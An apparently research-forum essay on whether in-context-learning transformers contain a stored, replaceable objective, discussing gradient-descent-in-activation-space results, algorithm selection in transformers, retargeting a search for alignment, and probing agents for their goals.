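
The dispute began when the commenter davidad called the paper strong evidence that mesa-optimizers really occur. The commenter nostalgebraist objected that these transformers don't explicitly represent their objective, which Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer.

nostalgebraist compared two kinds of program. One kind can differentiate: given ½(w − 1)² it returns w − 1, and given w⁴ it returns 4w³. The other kind only evaluates one formula, such as 5w − 3, which happens to be the gradient of a loss. The transformers only evaluate a formula, so nobody can hand them absolute error and have them descend that instead. On this view, "gradient descent on squared error" is the name of a single routine with no separate part for the loss. nostalgebraist added that if an optimizer doesn't have to accept new objectives, then every program optimizes something,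 since we can always pick a function that is highest when the program does whatever it does.

That last step goes too far, because a function picked that way is as useless for prediction as the squared distance to a network's own output. But from squared error and the step size, we can predict without running the network that the layer will overshoot on large inputs. The description is therefore informative even if the network doesn't store the loss. nostalgebraist agreed that the description isn't vacuous, as long as we read it as the name of one routine.

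Others defended davidad's wording. One argued that the transformers apply an optimization algorithm to a particular objective, which is how earlier work uses the term. Another accepted this as technically true but thought it missed what makes optimizers worrying, namely objectives that depend on real-world consequences. These transformers only improve how well a model fits the data in the prompt.

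The requirement of an explicit objective also seems too strict. Consider this rule, a form of Newton's method:

y ← y(1.5 − ½xy²)

If x is 4 and y starts at 0.4, the rule gives 0.472, 0.4977 and 0.49998, approaching 1/√4 = 0.5. Repeating it minimizes |x − 1/y²|, and most people would call that optimization. But a program that runs the rule never evaluates |x − 1/y²|, and we would have to rewrite the rule to find a cube root instead.

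A later forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, raises a different objection, that one gradient step on a linear model is just a linear map, so it is hardly surprising that a linear layer can represent it. This is only partly fair. For a fixed context, the answer is a linear function of the query, but the coefficients are sums of products of the context's inputs and outputs, which no single matrix multiplication can compute.

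The same author points out that plain gradient descent did not fully match the deeper networks in the 2022 paper. Von Oswald and colleagues got a match only with GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs and has one more parameter. A single extra parameter is unlikely to produce an accidental fit across many prompts. Still, the match is weaker evidence because they chose the form of the algorithm after seeing the mismatch.

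### Changing the loss through the prompt

Even the one-layer network accepts some new objectives. By choosing the pairs in the prompt, we can give it any quadratic loss that has a minimum. Suppose we want the implicit weights to minimize

½(w₁ − 2)² + 2(w₂ + 1)²

A prompt with two examples, input (1, 0) with output 2 and input (0, 2) with output −2, has exactly this squared-error loss, because ½(2w₂ + 2)² = 2(w₂ + 1)². Given this prompt, the network takes a step from zero toward (2, −1) without any change to its weights. This is probably the best reply to the claim that nothing in the network can be swapped.

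Absolute error is outside this family. If rᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ is the error on example i, then for any loss that adds up a function of the errors, the descent direction has the form

Σᵢ ψ(rᵢ) xᵢ

ψ(r) is r for squared error and the sign of r for absolute error. A network could compute ψ in one place, where we could find and edit it. But with squared error, ψ leaves the error unchanged, so the layer needs no component for it and there is nothing to edit. To switch the layer to absolute error, we would have to add a component that takes signs, because linear attention can't do that with any choice of weights. So nostalgebraist is right about the shape of the loss.

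### How much can change before it is a new circuit?

In this forum discussion, the original poster accepted that an optimizer might be a search process whose objective we can replace, but wasn't sure what that would require. Would it be enough if a prompt could switch a transformer between gradient descent on squared error, absolute error and the largest error? What if no prompt could do it, but changing one parameter inside the network could? And how much of a circuit can we change before we have built a new one instead of retargeting the old one? The poster suspected that there might be no clear cutoff, as with many terms in AI safety.

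On the two-point problem, the three losses have different minima:

| Loss | Descent direction | Minimum | Answer to the query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| squared error | Σ rᵢxᵢ | w = 0.6 | 1.8 |
| absolute error | Σ sign(rᵢ)xᵢ | w = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| largest error | sign(r)x for the worst example only | w = 0.667 | 2 |

A network could give all three answers with three separate routines and a switch, or with one routine for the loss Σ|rᵢ|ᵖ that stores the exponent p as a number. Setting p to 2 gives squared error, setting it to 1 gives absolute error, and setting it very large comes close to the largest error. Tests on these three losses would not distinguish the two designs.

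Setting p to 4 would distinguish the two networks. The network with the exponent then moves toward w = 0.642, the minimum of a loss it may never have used, while the network with the switch has no fourth routine. So a good test of replaceability uses an objective that the network has never pursued. Even the exponent allows only a limited family of losses (no value of p penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, for example), so replaceability seems to be a matter of degree.

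### Transformers that choose an algorithm from the context

A transformer can implement a switch of this kind. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) constructs networks that select a learning algorithm to suit the examples, even though the prompt doesn't specify which one to use.

Their basic component takes approximate gradient steps on a loss that the designer chooses. Its attention replaces the softmax with the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Several heads add up their ReLUs to approximate the derivative of the loss. For squared error, two are enough, because

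r = ReLU(r) − ReLU(−r)

To make the network less sensitive to outliers, we could instead limit the error to the range from −1 to 1:

ReLU(r + 1) − ReLU(r − 1) − 1

This is the ψ of the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. In a network built like this, the loss is located in a few heads, so we could replace it by editing their weights and adding another head or two, without changing the rest of the algorithm. Bai and colleagues proved that L + 1 layers can approximate L gradient steps in this way for a broad class of smooth convex losses.

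They describe two ways a network can choose between algorithms. It can examine the data before fitting anything, for instance to see whether the outputs are class labels, and then use logistic regression if they are and linear regression if they aren't. Or it can fit several models to some of the examples and keep whichever does best on the others.

The two-point problem illustrates the second method. Suppose the network fits (1, 1) without a penalty, which gives w = 1, and with the penalty ½w², which gives w = 0.5. It then tests both values on (2, 1), where they predict 2 and 1. The squared errors are 1 and 0, so the network keeps w = 0.5. If the second point were (2, 2), it would keep w = 1.

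Here the network computes a loss, and its choice depends on the result. If we overwrote the error of 0 with a 5, the network would have to switch to w = 1. This network fits the stored-loss claim much better than the one-layer network does. But the list of models is fixed in the weights, so the context can only select a penalty that the designers put there.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not what training produces. Bai and colleagues also trained a standard transformer on regression prompts with a noise level of either 0.1 or 0.5. The best ridge penalty is 25 times as large for the noisier prompts. With 20 examples, the transformer came close to the lowest possible error at both noise levels, which no fixed penalty could do.

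A trained transformer can adapt its in-context loss to the prompt, at least in the as-if sense. We can't tell from the errors how it does this. It might compare candidates on held-out examples, estimate the noise directly, or average two fits. Testing it at a noise level of 0.2 would help a little, since a network that can only choose between two penalties would have to use a wrong one for those prompts.

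For language models, working out the objective may be most of the task. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of Germany. "Berlin" is a good continuation, but so is another quiz question. A few solved examples mainly show the model which kind of continuation is wanted, whereas in a regression prompt that is already clear. nostalgebraist argued similarly in the original dispute that if language models work out their objective from the context, a fixed routine for squared error can't explain how.

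### Retargeting a search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed making AI systems safe by replacing their objectives. We would find the AI's internal concept for whatever we want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, find its internal search process, and then rewire the search to aim at that concept. If this worked, the network's objective would be the one we chose, though we could still choose badly.

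The plan needs the network to contain a usable concept of the goal, but *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that the concepts corresponding to what we care about could be very fuzzy. The plan also needs the network to contain a search that takes its goal as an input, a property that nostalgebraist found missing in the regression transformers.

Several commenters doubted that capable systems would have such a search. Considering every plan is too slow, so an efficient system relies on heuristics, and these may suit only one goal. One commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose methods for judging positions would be of little use if we wanted it to maximize its number of pawns instead of winning.

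A corridor with squares numbered from −5 to 5 shows the problem. The search algorithm A* always explores the square with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. Suppose it starts at 0 and its goal is at 5. The goal's position is used both in the test for whether A* has arrived and in the estimate of steps remaining. If we change the goal to −5 in the test but not in the estimate, A* explores all five squares on the right before any on the left.

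Wentworth replied that a system can generate heuristics for whatever goal it has. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives a distance estimate that works for any start and end point. Whether a network learns to do this probably depends on its training. If the goal never changes, as with the Sokoban network, training puts little pressure on the network to keep the goal separate from the heuristics. A network that has to pursue many goals would benefit more from a general method for generating heuristics.

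*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to test the idea on an agent with about 5 million weights. The agent plays Craftax, a Minecraft-like game with many possible subgoals, such as gathering resources, fighting monsters and making tools. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the agent's subgoals from its activations, but these did no better than probes trained on the raw observations. Steering the activations along the probes' directions did not give the agent new goals.

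Changing the weights worked better. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, were enough to make the original do as well as the fine-tuned copy.

The researchers found sets of weights tied to particular goals but no common place to insert an arbitrary one, which suggests that this isn't retargeting, though it may look like it. They think the agent probably has reflexes for each goal and no long-term planning that they could redirect. If so, the size of an edit is a poor measure of how easily a goal can be replaced, because strengthening a few reflexes also takes only a small edit.

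The coding model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied is closer to what Wentworth needs, but they replaced one familiar instruction with another and didn't show that a search uses the instruction. Nobody seems to have found a general search in a trained network and redirected it to a goal of their choice.

### Detecting an agent's objective

In *High-level interpretability*, Colognese and Jose (2023) want to detect objectives and eventually modify them. They define an internal objective as the criterion an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to its target outcome. The mechanism doesn't have to be a search. In a thermostat, for example, the number that represents the desired temperature counts as the objective.

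The thermostat also shows that replaceability and search are separate properties. We can change its target from 20 to 25 degrees without changing anything else, although it never compares alternatives. The regression transformer does search, moving step by step toward a better model, but at least the shape of its loss can't be replaced, because the network has no setting for a different kind of error.

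To apply the definition, we have to find the mechanism that selects actions, find the criterion it uses, and work out what the criterion refers to. Colognese and Jose tried part of this on networks that steer a mouse through a maze. One network had learned to go to the cheese and another to go to the top-right corner, and they used a network with random weights as a baseline.

In the middle and later layers, probes located the cheese more accurately in the cheese-seeking network than in the other two. When the mazes also contained a red gem, which is irrelevant to the cheese-seeking network's objective, probes located the gem in that network about as well as in the random network. Both results fit the prediction that a network keeps the information its objective requires and loses the rest. The gem result is less clear, because even in the input image the gem was harder to locate with probes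 than the cheese.

However, the probes could also locate the mouse, whose own position isn't its goal. The network needs both positions to choose a route, so we can't tell from good probe accuracy which one is the objective. Colognese and Jose acknowledge that their criteria don't yet separate objectives from other information an agent uses, and that they have no method for finding the action-selection mechanism. Without one, they could only guess that the objective is somewhere in the middle or later layers.

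They also had to correct their explanation of what a probe measures. They had treated its accuracy as a stand-in for mutual information, or how much the activations reveal about the maze. A commenter pointed out that processing an image can't add information about the maze, so no later layer can contain more than the input. Probes instead measure how easily a simple model can extract that information. The better score for the cheese therefore means that the network has made the cheese's position easier to extract. This is some evidence that the network uses the position, but it doesn't show what for. *Trying to isolate objectives*, an earlier attempt to find a reinforcement-learning model's objective, also ended without a reliable method, and its author describes the approach as flawed.

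### Which questions need a stored objective?

The best argument that the loss is in the network is that the regression transformer, when given new pairs, takes a step on a new quadratic loss using the same weights. This is why von Oswald can describe in-context learning as repurposing an optimizer that training has already built. The best argument against is that the network contains only an update rule, and we supply the loss. Squared error and the inner-product loss describe the same single step equally well, so choosing between them changes nothing in the weights. For the one-layer network, both arguments seem partly right, because the network's activations contain the data in the loss but we chose to describe the step with squared error.

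Many practical questions don't depend on whether the loss is in the network or only in our description of it. To predict the network's answer to a new prompt, we need the update rule, the starting point and the number of steps. To repair the sequence models that paired outputs with unrelated inputs, von Oswald and colleagues needed to know how those models build their training sets.

We can also study how well a system recovers from disturbances even if we haven't found an objective in it. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a predictable target configuration, and calls it robust if it does so from a wide range of starting points. For a looped transformer on the two-point problem, we could change the implicit weight to 0.2 or 1.5 partway through and see whether the weight still ends near 0.6. If it does, we can rely on the transformer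 to correct errors of that size.

A stored objective matters when we want to change what a network optimizes for without losing its abilities. To do that, we need to find a part of the network we can edit, not just a loss that fits its behaviour. We also need to check that, after the edit, the rest of the network optimizes the new objective as competently as it did the old one.
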